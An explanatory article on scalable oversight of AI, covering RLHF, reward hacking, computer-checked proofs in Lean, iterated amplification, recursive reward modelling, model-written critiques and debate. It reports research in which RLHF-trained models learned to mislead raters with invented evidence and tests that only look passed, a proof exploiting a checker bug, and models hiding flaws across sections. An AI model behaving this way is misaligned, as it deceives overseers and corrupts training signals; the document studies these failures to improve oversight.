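# Scalable oversight: how weaker supervisors might align stronger AI, and how mathematics and ethics combine in the case for it

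## What scalable oversight is and why it was proposed

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for reliable ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person, a weaker AI system, or a person with AI help. Proposed methods include amplification, which splits a hard question into parts that a person can judge, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The case for such methods is partly mathematical, because it rests on theorems about what a limited judge can verify, and partly ethical, because somebody has to say whose judgment counts and why. These methods all respond to a weakness in how companies train language models today.

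### Training from human approval

Most companies shape their models' behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

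Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R* measures what the developers want, such as a program that works. R^human is the judgment of a human rater with limited time. R^train is an automated imitation of that judgment. Training directly increases only R^train, so R* rises only to the extent that the three are correlated.

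Suppose a model is being trained to write plans for long medical studies. Testing a plan by running the study would take years and may hurt patients if the plan is bad, so a rater reads the plan instead. One twenty-page plan looks sensible, but on page fourteen the comparison group differs from the treated group in a way that will ruin the result. A specialist would find the flaw in an afternoon, but the rater has only ten minutes, misses it, and gives the plan the same mark as a sound one. The training signal then doesn't favour the sound plan, and it favours the flawed plan if that one reads more confidently.

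Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on almost exactly this task. Their grader was a frozen copy of the initial model. For each research goal, the grader had a list of ten requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper with the same goal. A plan's score was the share of requirements it met without breaking any of seven general guidelines. In early runs the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on more of the ten requirements, and language models tend to favour length when they act as judges. The researchers then set a strict limit on the length of the final plan. After training with that limit, machine-learning experts preferred the new model's plans to the old model's for 70% of the goals, so an imperfect grader can evidently teach something. But the researchers could correct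 the length problem because it was easy to see, and a spoiled comparison group on page fourteen would not have been as obvious. The experts also judged the plans only on paper, and nobody carried them out.

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects faults that are harder to see. They compared each model before and after RLHF, using tasks for which they knew the correct verdicts. In one task, paid raters saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, raters with programming experience, all students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to imitate ratings of that task and one trained on general chatbot preferences.

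| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three cases, and in the first, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. After training, the models picked out or invented supporting evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. They wrote such programs because the training reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose that reward because human raters in a pilot study mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The models were small and old by today's standards, and raters would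 have done better with an hour than with three minutes. But the time limit artificially creates the gap between rater and task that a more capable model would create without any limit.

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well with its grader without doing what its designers built the grader to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. Designers might instead notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward bleach use, but then the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach case illustrates Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

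Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, gave a neater example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained against one opponent of fixed, modest strength soon becomes a bad Go player. It finds moves that work only because that opponent fails to punish them, so it loses badly to anyone strong. Irving, once a decent amateur, says his own play declined in the same way after too many games against weak opponents. The fixed opponent stands for the human rater, whose scores for an AI keep rising after the AI's skill has stopped improving.

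Even a strong grader may not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go system. The programs won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well, and the weakness remained after KataGo had trained against the attack. A grader therefore needs to have no gap that optimisation can reach, and high average skill does not guarantee that.

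### From costly feedback to outmatched supervisors

Amodei and colleagues listed scalable oversight as an open problem in 2016 because people lack the time to evaluate every attempt carefully. They suggested that the right standard for a cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so designers rely on quick checks, such as looking for visible dirt. The paper's main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system receives the careful evaluation on a small fraction of attempts and has to learn which quick checks predict it. As a first experiment, the paper proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a simple control task. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the quick check a worse predictor of the careful evaluation, so a system that relies on that prediction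 has some reason not to hide messes.

All of this assumes that someone can check what the system has done, and by 2021 that assumption had begun to weaken. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still treated scalable oversight as a way to save labour with ordinary systems, but considered it a safety problem for artificial general intelligence, because at some point people will be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight in line with this newer view, as the problem of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant ...". Supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable when the model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is acting to mislead them.

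The two definitions describe problems with different remedies. More money helps with the 2016 problem because it buys a greater number of careful evaluations. It helps much less with the 2022 problem, because even the best specialists, given unlimited time, may not produce one label that a company can be sure of. Semi-supervised learning is also hard to apply there, since it needs a few true evaluations to learn from. The lack of reliable labels also makes this problem hard to study. Bowman and colleagues favoured sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result afterwards, because the experts can still supply the missing labels.

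The older problem remains. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both motives, the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports finding no literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces. Some definitions no longer mention humans. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The later definitions agree only that the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises.

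### A training signal or a check at the time of use

An overseer's verdict can be used to train an AI system or to check its actions once it is in use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the first use, framing scalable oversight as the problem of supplying accurate supervision during training for tasks too complex for people to check directly. In the second use, the verdict approves or blocks a particular action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol of this type for AI agents that act in many steps.

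Errors do different damage when oversight is used to train a model and when it is used to check the model's actions at the time of use. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error, because it averages over many examples. Goel and colleagues say that their grader's scores need only point in the right direction. Systematic error is more harmful, because training leads the model to find whatever the grader overrates and produce more of it. With a check at the time of use, a single wrong approval may allow an irreversible action, even if the check is accurate on average. However, if the check's results never feed back into training, the check does not by itself teach the model how to pass it. A capable model that can work out how the check operates may still get past it, and agents may act too often or too fast for anyone to review.

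How far companies already use scalable oversight depends on which methods the term covers. Irving describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as some mixture of character training, heavy monitoring and scalable oversight, by which he means models helping to supervise themselves as they get stronger. He also believes, though he has no inside knowledge of the recent period, that companies have been training models against the models' own critiques for some time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. These claims can both be right, because the common practice of asking a model to grade its own work doesn't require a protocol with fixed rules and an argument for why the grades should be accurate.

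### Checking and producing

The field's central hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, but confirming that the finished grid obeys the rules takes a minute. If the same holds for research plans, legal arguments and computer code, a supervisor doesn't need to be as capable as the system it supervises.

Computer scientists define this precisely. Let a checker V take a claim x and a certificate w, which is whatever the producer offers in support of x. V is sound if it rejects every w whenever x is false, and complete if it accepts some w whenever x is true. Soundness is attractive for oversight because it applies to every certificate, even one from a producer far cleverer than the checker. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were not sound checkers, because for many wrong answers some argument persuaded them, and the model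 learned in training to produce it.

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to the ideal. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so explicit that a program can verify each step. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that this verifying program, the kernel, is about 8,000 lines long. They compare it to a cryptographic verifier, a small trusted program that checks the output of an untrusted search. The search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

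This arrangement was relied on heavily during 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It soon withdrew three over a sign error, none of which included Lean code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, more than any person will read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author could not compile the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for a certain logic puzzle has exponentially growing running time. Lean had verified the result, but *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, called the first version he received completely unreadable. It is hard to think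 of better evidence that a weak party can supervise a strong one than a program with no knowledge of complexity theory certifying an argument that one of the subject's founders could not follow.

One limit of the check is that it can't establish whether the theorem was stated as intended. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code compiles and looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass Lean's check, but Lean can't detect that the author meant something else. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk: the kernel confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but humans remain responsible for checking that the stated theorem is the intended one. The mismatch can be innocent. In about 38 of the OpenAI papers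 that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

Reading a formal statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. But checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

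*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in the accompanying text. A theorem can therefore be proved in Lean while the prose that people read and learn from gives a different argument, which may be wrong.

The kernel can also fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid. It exploited a bug in the kernel, and it also passed an outdated version of a second, independent checker through an unrelated bug. Lean's creator describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). As in the Go example, a search process found a weakness in the system it was up against. But another user then reduced the exploit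 to a short proof of a contradiction, which left no doubt that the checker was at fault, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, one of which had a formal proof of its own consistency, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Human raters have no equivalent of the short contradiction, so nothing signals when a persuasive wrong answer gets past them.

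### Where no checker exists

Most work that people want from AI systems resembles the research plan more than the theorem. Goel and colleagues made checking a plan easier than producing one by giving their grader a list of requirements, drawn from a finished paper, that the plan-writing model lacked. No such paper exists for a question that nobody has answered yet. Irving draws a similar line between verifiable tasks with clean rewards and "fuzzier" ones that call for intuition or loose planning. He says companies can train on the fuzzy tasks by having models judge the results, but that this eventually breaks down.

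A research plan can in principle be tested by running the study, but ethical tasks often have no such test. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system who should receive the next donor kidney. A program can check the blood types and the arithmetic of expected survival. But no experiment could settle whether a young patient's extra years outweigh an older patient's longer wait, and there are no agreed axioms from which to derive the answer. The hospital could write down a rule and have a program check every decision against it, but all the disagreement would then be about which rule to choose. Specification risk, a side issue for most theorems, would be nearly the whole problem.

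Whether a weak judge can reach the right verdict is therefore a separate question from what makes a verdict right. In mathematics the second question hardly comes up, because a proof either follows the rules or does not, so all the effort can go into the first. In the kidney case, a protocol might reliably lead the judge to the verdict that meets its designers' standard, but that standard might still be bad.

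The literature has offered standards from the beginning, usually in passing. For Amodei and colleagues, the standard was whether the user would be happy after a few hours of inspection. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* has the system satisfy the sentence "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it." *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of safety benchmarks, lists scalable oversight's close resemblance to alignment with "idealized preferences" among the dubious intuitive arguments for working on it. Whether or not that argument is dubious, both earlier standards resemble idealized preferences, because each appeals to a judgment that nobody has actually made, under conditions better than the real ones. The first relies on the user's judgment and the second on the designers', so neither includes the judgment of an affected third party, such as the patient who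 does not get the kidney.

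## Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones

A rater who has ten minutes to judge a research plan would judge it better with a few days and a capable staff. Amplification is meant to supply the staff by giving the overseer AI helpers. The overseer asks each helper about one part of the question that is small enough for a weak model to handle.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, iterated amplification, for tasks "beyond human scale". One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Human judgments of such designs may be far from the best possible, and evidence about how a real system turned out takes about ten years to arrive.

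### Iterated amplification

To answer a question Q, a human H asks a model X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then writes a final answer A. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one human and several copies of the model. X then learns to predict A from Q without the subquestions. The improved X replaces the old one as H's helper, so the team can answer somewhat harder questions, and the process repeats.

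At first X answers at random and is no use to H, so it learns only the easy answers that H can give without help. After that, H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning by imitating their joint answers. Because people are slow, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and it replaces H most of the time.

The loop has no answer key, so a good answer is whatever H assembles from the answers to the parts. For the transit designs, the parts might be construction cost, capacity on the busiest routes and the groups of passengers each design serves badly. Somebody then has to weigh a faster commute for many people against a worse one for a few. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments, and they hope X will learn these along with everything else. The ethical content of iterated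 amplification is therefore mostly in how H combines the answers.

Their experiments involved no value judgments and no human. A short program played H in five puzzles. One puzzle gives the model a rule σ that rearranges 64 items and asks where item x ends up after, say, 13 applications. The program splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1. It asks X where x lands after six applications, asks where that item lands after six more, and looks up the last move itself:

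σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

The other puzzles were following a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, finding which tree in a forest contains a given point, and finding the shortest path through a network. X learned all five. It was at worst modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. The splitting program had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

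So the loop can be stable without an answer key, which was not obvious beforehand. But the researchers had chosen puzzles that a program could split, and they say the results give no evidence about whether people can split real questions. When OpenAI, where they worked, announced the method, it said it had not yet used a human as the training signal.

### The argument by induction

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post outlining Christiano's scheme, describes the hope that an AI trained this way will remain aligned with its user's interests and still perform as well as the best alternatives. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, compare the reasoning behind a closely related method to a proof by induction. To prove a statement for every whole number, mathematicians prove it for the first number and then prove that it carries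 over from each number to the next. For amplification the argument would run:

1. The starting point is trustworthy.
2. If the model Xₖ is trustworthy, so is the team of H and several copies of Xₖ, and the team can answer harder questions.
3. If the team is trustworthy, so is Xₖ₊₁, the model trained on its answers.

It follows that every later model is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

The process has to start from the human, because the untrained model answers at random. To answer a question like "How fast are the buses?", H only needs to be able to read a timetable. For "How much does a late bus matter?", we have to assume that H's values are the right ones to start from. The later steps cannot correct a bad starting point, because they only preserve what was there.

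Going from one model to a team of models works only if hard questions can be split into easier ones and a team of honest models is honest as a whole. The second condition can fail even if no model lies. For example, a hundred clerks can each do a sum honestly without any of them knowing that together they are planning a fraud.

Training works only if the new model, X, behaves like the team on questions outside its training data. X learns only the team's final answers, not how the team splits questions, so it may reach those answers by a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient. But an overseer who has read every subquestion still doesn't know how X reaches its answers. *AI Alignment* describes a similar difficulty with Leike and colleagues' method, which depends on how well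 people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in the trained models.

Induction also requires each step to preserve the property completely, but in the permutation puzzle each step lost a little accuracy even with a flawless H. During training, the model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was a little less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes grow along the chain or training can reduce them.

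### Recursive reward modelling

In the iterated amplification experiments, the team wrote an answer and the model copied it. In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues' method, the model writes its own answer and the team grades it. The first agent, A₁, trains on ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps the human evaluate A₂'s work, A₂ helps the human evaluate A₃'s, and so on.

The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training attempt would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, though few could write the novel.

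With Leike and colleagues' method, the model can give answers the team could not have written, and the overseer doesn't need to know how to do the task. The drawback is that the overseer sees less of the reasoning. Leike and colleagues expect that imitating an expert's reasoning would produce more interpretable agents, but doubt that it would be economically competitive. Two studies from 2023 support the point about interpretability. *Iterated Decomposition* notes that when a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. If a separate copy of the model has to answer from the written reasoning alone, the answer must depend on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* finds that splitting a question into subquestions makes the model's stated reasoning more faithful. The two methods are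 closely related, though. Leike and colleagues call theirs an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications of amplification to learn a reward from the team's judgments.

Recursive reward modelling depends on evaluation being easier than production, but Leike and colleagues point out an exception. If the question is whether a dam will hold, judging the answer "yes" takes as much work as finding it. They argue that evaluation is again easier than production if the user also asks for an explanation.

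The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check plot, grammar and character but nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing one, training may push the agent towards copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions. They say their approach is agnostic about whose preferences the list should reflect. That is a fair limit for a technical paper, but a team that draws up such a list is already partly deciding whose preferences count.

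Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested this idea with human raters on a realistic task. Their program cut a novel into pieces, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each piece, then summarised the summaries, until one was left. Raters compared the higher-level summaries by reading the lower-level ones. Having them read the book instead would have cost more than fifty times as much per data point. For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score human summaries sometimes received. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they accumulated errors from every level.

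### An error that no section contains

Some of those errors came from splitting the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Anyone who reads the chapter can correct that mistake, but other mistakes are harder to locate.

Suppose a health ministry receives a 300-page report that recommends home visits for frail elderly patients, at a cost of £60 million a year. The overseer gives each of the report's ten sections to a separate copy of a model. Section 4 estimates that the visits will save £40 million by keeping patients out of hospital. Section 7 estimates that hospitals will save £35 million by closing beds. Section 10 adds the two, gets £75 million and concludes that the programme pays for itself. Each copy reports, correctly,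 that the evidence and arithmetic in its section are sound. But the beds can close only because fewer patients arrive, and the £40 million already includes the savings from closing them, so the programme loses £20 million a year.

The overseer reading ten short summaries will notice this only if the summaries of sections 4 and 7 both say where the money comes from, and a competent summary might well leave that out. Marking each part more accurately wouldn't help either. Wu and colleagues' raters judged each summary only against the text directly below it, and by that standard all ten deserve full marks.

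The overseer could have helpers compare sections in pairs, which would work for this report because ten sections make only 45 pairs. Comparing single pages would take 44,850 comparisons and would still miss a mistake that involves three pages. Asking whether the report counts any saving twice takes much less work, but somebody has to think of that question.

Wu and colleagues describe a worse case, in which love or resentment builds up in a novel through details that are each too slight for a chapter summary. Suppose every section of the ministry's report also proposes a small charge of £30 a year on patients. Each helper leaves the charge out of the summary as trivial, and a pensioner ends up paying £300 a year. The overseer never gets to consider the moral question of whether that is too much. A model could deliberately hide a flaw by scattering it in this way, which is the worry behind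 obfuscated arguments.

Wu and colleagues thought that a model which learned how to split a task, instead of following a fixed rule, might avoid some of these failures but perhaps not all. Recent work still proposes splitting tasks but has not settled that doubt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists splitting among the possible ways to supervise "fuzzy" tasks. People would check the easier parts, and a protocol would use their verdicts to judge the whole. That judgment could be used to train an agent, or to test whether an agent trained on a substitute task had learned the real one. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review safeguards for AI agents, including the related idea of supervising the process as well as the result. They warn that studies of agents are hard to compare because they use different tasks and threat models and report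 their results differently.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses an AI system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. With thousands of participants, training the system to maximise endorsement might produce short statements with little content, and the paper proposes AI assistance and splitting as ways to supervise it. Splitting would run into the pensioner's problem again. If two people in every group of fifty share a concern, each group's summary may drop it, even though 4,000 people in a city of 100,000 share it.

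### Critiques written by models

An overseer may not need to split the report if a model can read all of it and point to the fault. An overseer who is told that section 7 counts money from section 4 has to read only those two passages. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write such critiques, on the assumption that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. In one example, a model summarises a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. People who were shown the models' critiques found about 50% more faults in summaries.

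Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the models reported every fault they could recognise. They trained the same model to write answers, to say whether an answer had a fault, and to describe the fault. If the model is better at detecting faults than describing them, some of what it detects never reaches the overseer. An overseer told only that section 7 is faulty, for example, would still have thirty pages to search. The researchers found no clear trend of the gap between detecting and describing faults closing as models grew.

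A critique can itself be wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares two critiques of the same faulty program. One describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and the other contains no errors but mentions only trivial points. Because neither is plainly better, the researchers had contractors plant bugs in code and then judge each critique for completeness, invented bugs and nitpicking as separate questions.

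*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) goes further and has critics criticise critiques. It hypothesises that judging a critique of a critique is easier than judging the critique itself, and reports supporting evidence from experiments with people and with models, up to critiques of critiques of critiques. In the ministry's case, a second model might object that sections 4 and 7 cover different hospitals, and the overseer could settle this by comparing two lists. The method works as long as each dispute is more specific than the last and overseers trust the critics to the right degree. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes how hard it is to keep raters from accepting an AI fact-checker's mistakes or ignoring it when it is right.

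### Principles written down

A critic needs a standard to judge answers by. Getting the setting right is an uncontroversial standard for a summary, but whether an answer is harmful depends on somebody's values. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a method that states those values in a short list of principles. In the first stage, the model criticises its own answers against a principle, rewrites them and trains on the rewritten versions. In the second, it uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human labels of harm in reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted AI to help supervise other AI. It also wanted fewer evasive refusals, more transparency about the governing principles, and a way to change the goal without collecting new labels.

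Here the ethical principles are stated in writing. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) contrasts them with the values left implicit in the many ratings that make up ordinary human feedback. A critic of Anthropic's choices can quote the sentence they object to, which isn't possible with ratings. *Constitutional AI* also makes the reasonable point that developers always choose some principles, even if they never write them down.

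A specific text settles more than a general one. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested training on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. But a principle that broad doesn't determine who should get the kidney in the earlier hospital example. If a model trained on it prefers the younger patient, that preference comes from how the model interprets "best". A specific rule, such as one favouring the patient who has waited longest, would leave less to the model's interpretation.

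Feedback from principles saves the cost of human labels but does not necessarily improve the verdicts. A model that cannot detect a flaw in its own plan will also miss it when grading the plan. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) adds that producing answers and reviewing them compete for the same capacity, and that the incentives favour producing. Goel and colleagues' grader partly avoided sharing the planner's blind spots because its requirements came from a finished paper.

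### Knowledge that does not split

Critics of splitting most often object that some knowledge can't be divided into parts. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues this using the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. (HCH is an imaginary, endless tree of people who consult one another, the ideal that iterated amplification approximates.) Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. He answered with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

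The work of checking an answer to this puzzle can be split between helpers. For n = 288 and x = 204, one helper can add the numbers from 1 to 203 while another adds those from 205 to 288, and both will get 20,706. According to the post, spelled-out steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but it is doubtful that any number of such steps would have produced them.

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If a team of ten copies does 10% better than one copy alone, it still provides a useful training signal, and the trained model can develop its own intuitions. This addresses the worry about inefficiency, but it doesn't cover the case where the team does no better than one copy. The essay *Intuition* explains why that might happen. It describes thinking as built from mental "primitives", operations whose results we are aware of but whose workings are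 hidden from us, such as catching a ball or sizing up a chess position. People usually acquire new primitives through long experience, and a helper that answers only one small question gets very little. Replacing H with an expert brings in the expert's primitives, but the tree can't add many more.

Defenders have a stronger reply: leave the intuition whole and split only the evaluation. Recursive reward modelling already does this, because the team only needs to be able to evaluate the agent's answer, however the agent found it. The reply seems right for mathematics, and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 support it. It is weaker where the evaluation also depends on intuition. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. The hospital can still check her record, because it can see whether her patients got worse. A model's record is weaker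 evidence, since a model that was reliable only where people could check it would have an equally good one.

Moral intuitions don't even have a record of that kind. Suppose a member of the transplant committee feels that ranking patients by expected survival is unfair to disabled people, but can't derive this from any principle she accepts. The committee has split the decision into survival, waiting time and urgency, and her objection doesn't fit under any of them. Her objection may come from bias, or the list may lack something that matters, the kind of omission Leike and colleagues warned about. Having more helpers work through the same three headings would not show the committee which explanation is right.

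## Debate between AIs and what has been proved about it

In the health ministry's report, the hard part was knowing which passages to compare. In a debate, a second AI system that has read the whole report searches for those passages and argues against the first system. The overseer then reads only the passages in dispute. Model-written critiques work in a similar way, but in a debate the other side can reply, and the reward depends on who wins.

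### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic version in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge, told for example to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to agree on a lie. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as the strongest Go programs have done.

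Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

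All the possible points and replies form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it, so the debaters don't list every argument for either place. If each of 20 statements allowed only two replies, the tree would have more than a million paths, and the judge would read one. That path is informative only if both debaters choose their strongest move at every step. For the same reason, Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. If she does, she admits that Bali beat Alaska and loses the debate.

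The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar facing an equally able opponent should expect to lose, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical question and give reasons why it might fail. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are also a problem, because refuting one piece proves little. To address this, they propose that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an attack succeeds only if that confidence is too high.

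Judges also have to reward debaters who admit they don't know, but only if they can defend the admission, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can tell.

### Debating about pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only a few of the bright pixels in each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time with four.

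In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announced their digits and then took turns revealing pixels until they reached the same total of six or four. A player could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

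The comparison was fair even though choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, because the researchers played every image against all nine possible lies and counted a loss if any of them succeeded. Accuracy depended heavily on making the liar announce its lie in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, and could switch digits during the game, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect that their rules caused this, because players could reveal only bright pixels, while disproving an 8 could take a black pixel where the 8 would be white.

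The experiment shows that rivals who select the evidence can make a weak judge much more accurate. It didn't test whether training produces honest debaters, because the researchers assigned the honest role and the players were search programs that could consult the judge thousands of times before each move. Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In these informal trials, they found lying extremely difficult.

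"AI Safety via Debate" concedes that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in images and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Two debaters arguing over who should get the donor kidney could soon settle a dispute about a blood test. But if they disagree only about which patient deserves it more, they have no further fact to show the judge, and the verdict depends on the judge's own opinion.

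### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The theorems about debate come from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. In its terms, the two AI systems in a debate are provers, which make claims, and the judge is the verifier, which checks them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n. When n is 100, a polynomial-time program that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, whereas an exponential-time program that takes 2ⁿ steps finishes in about 10³⁰.

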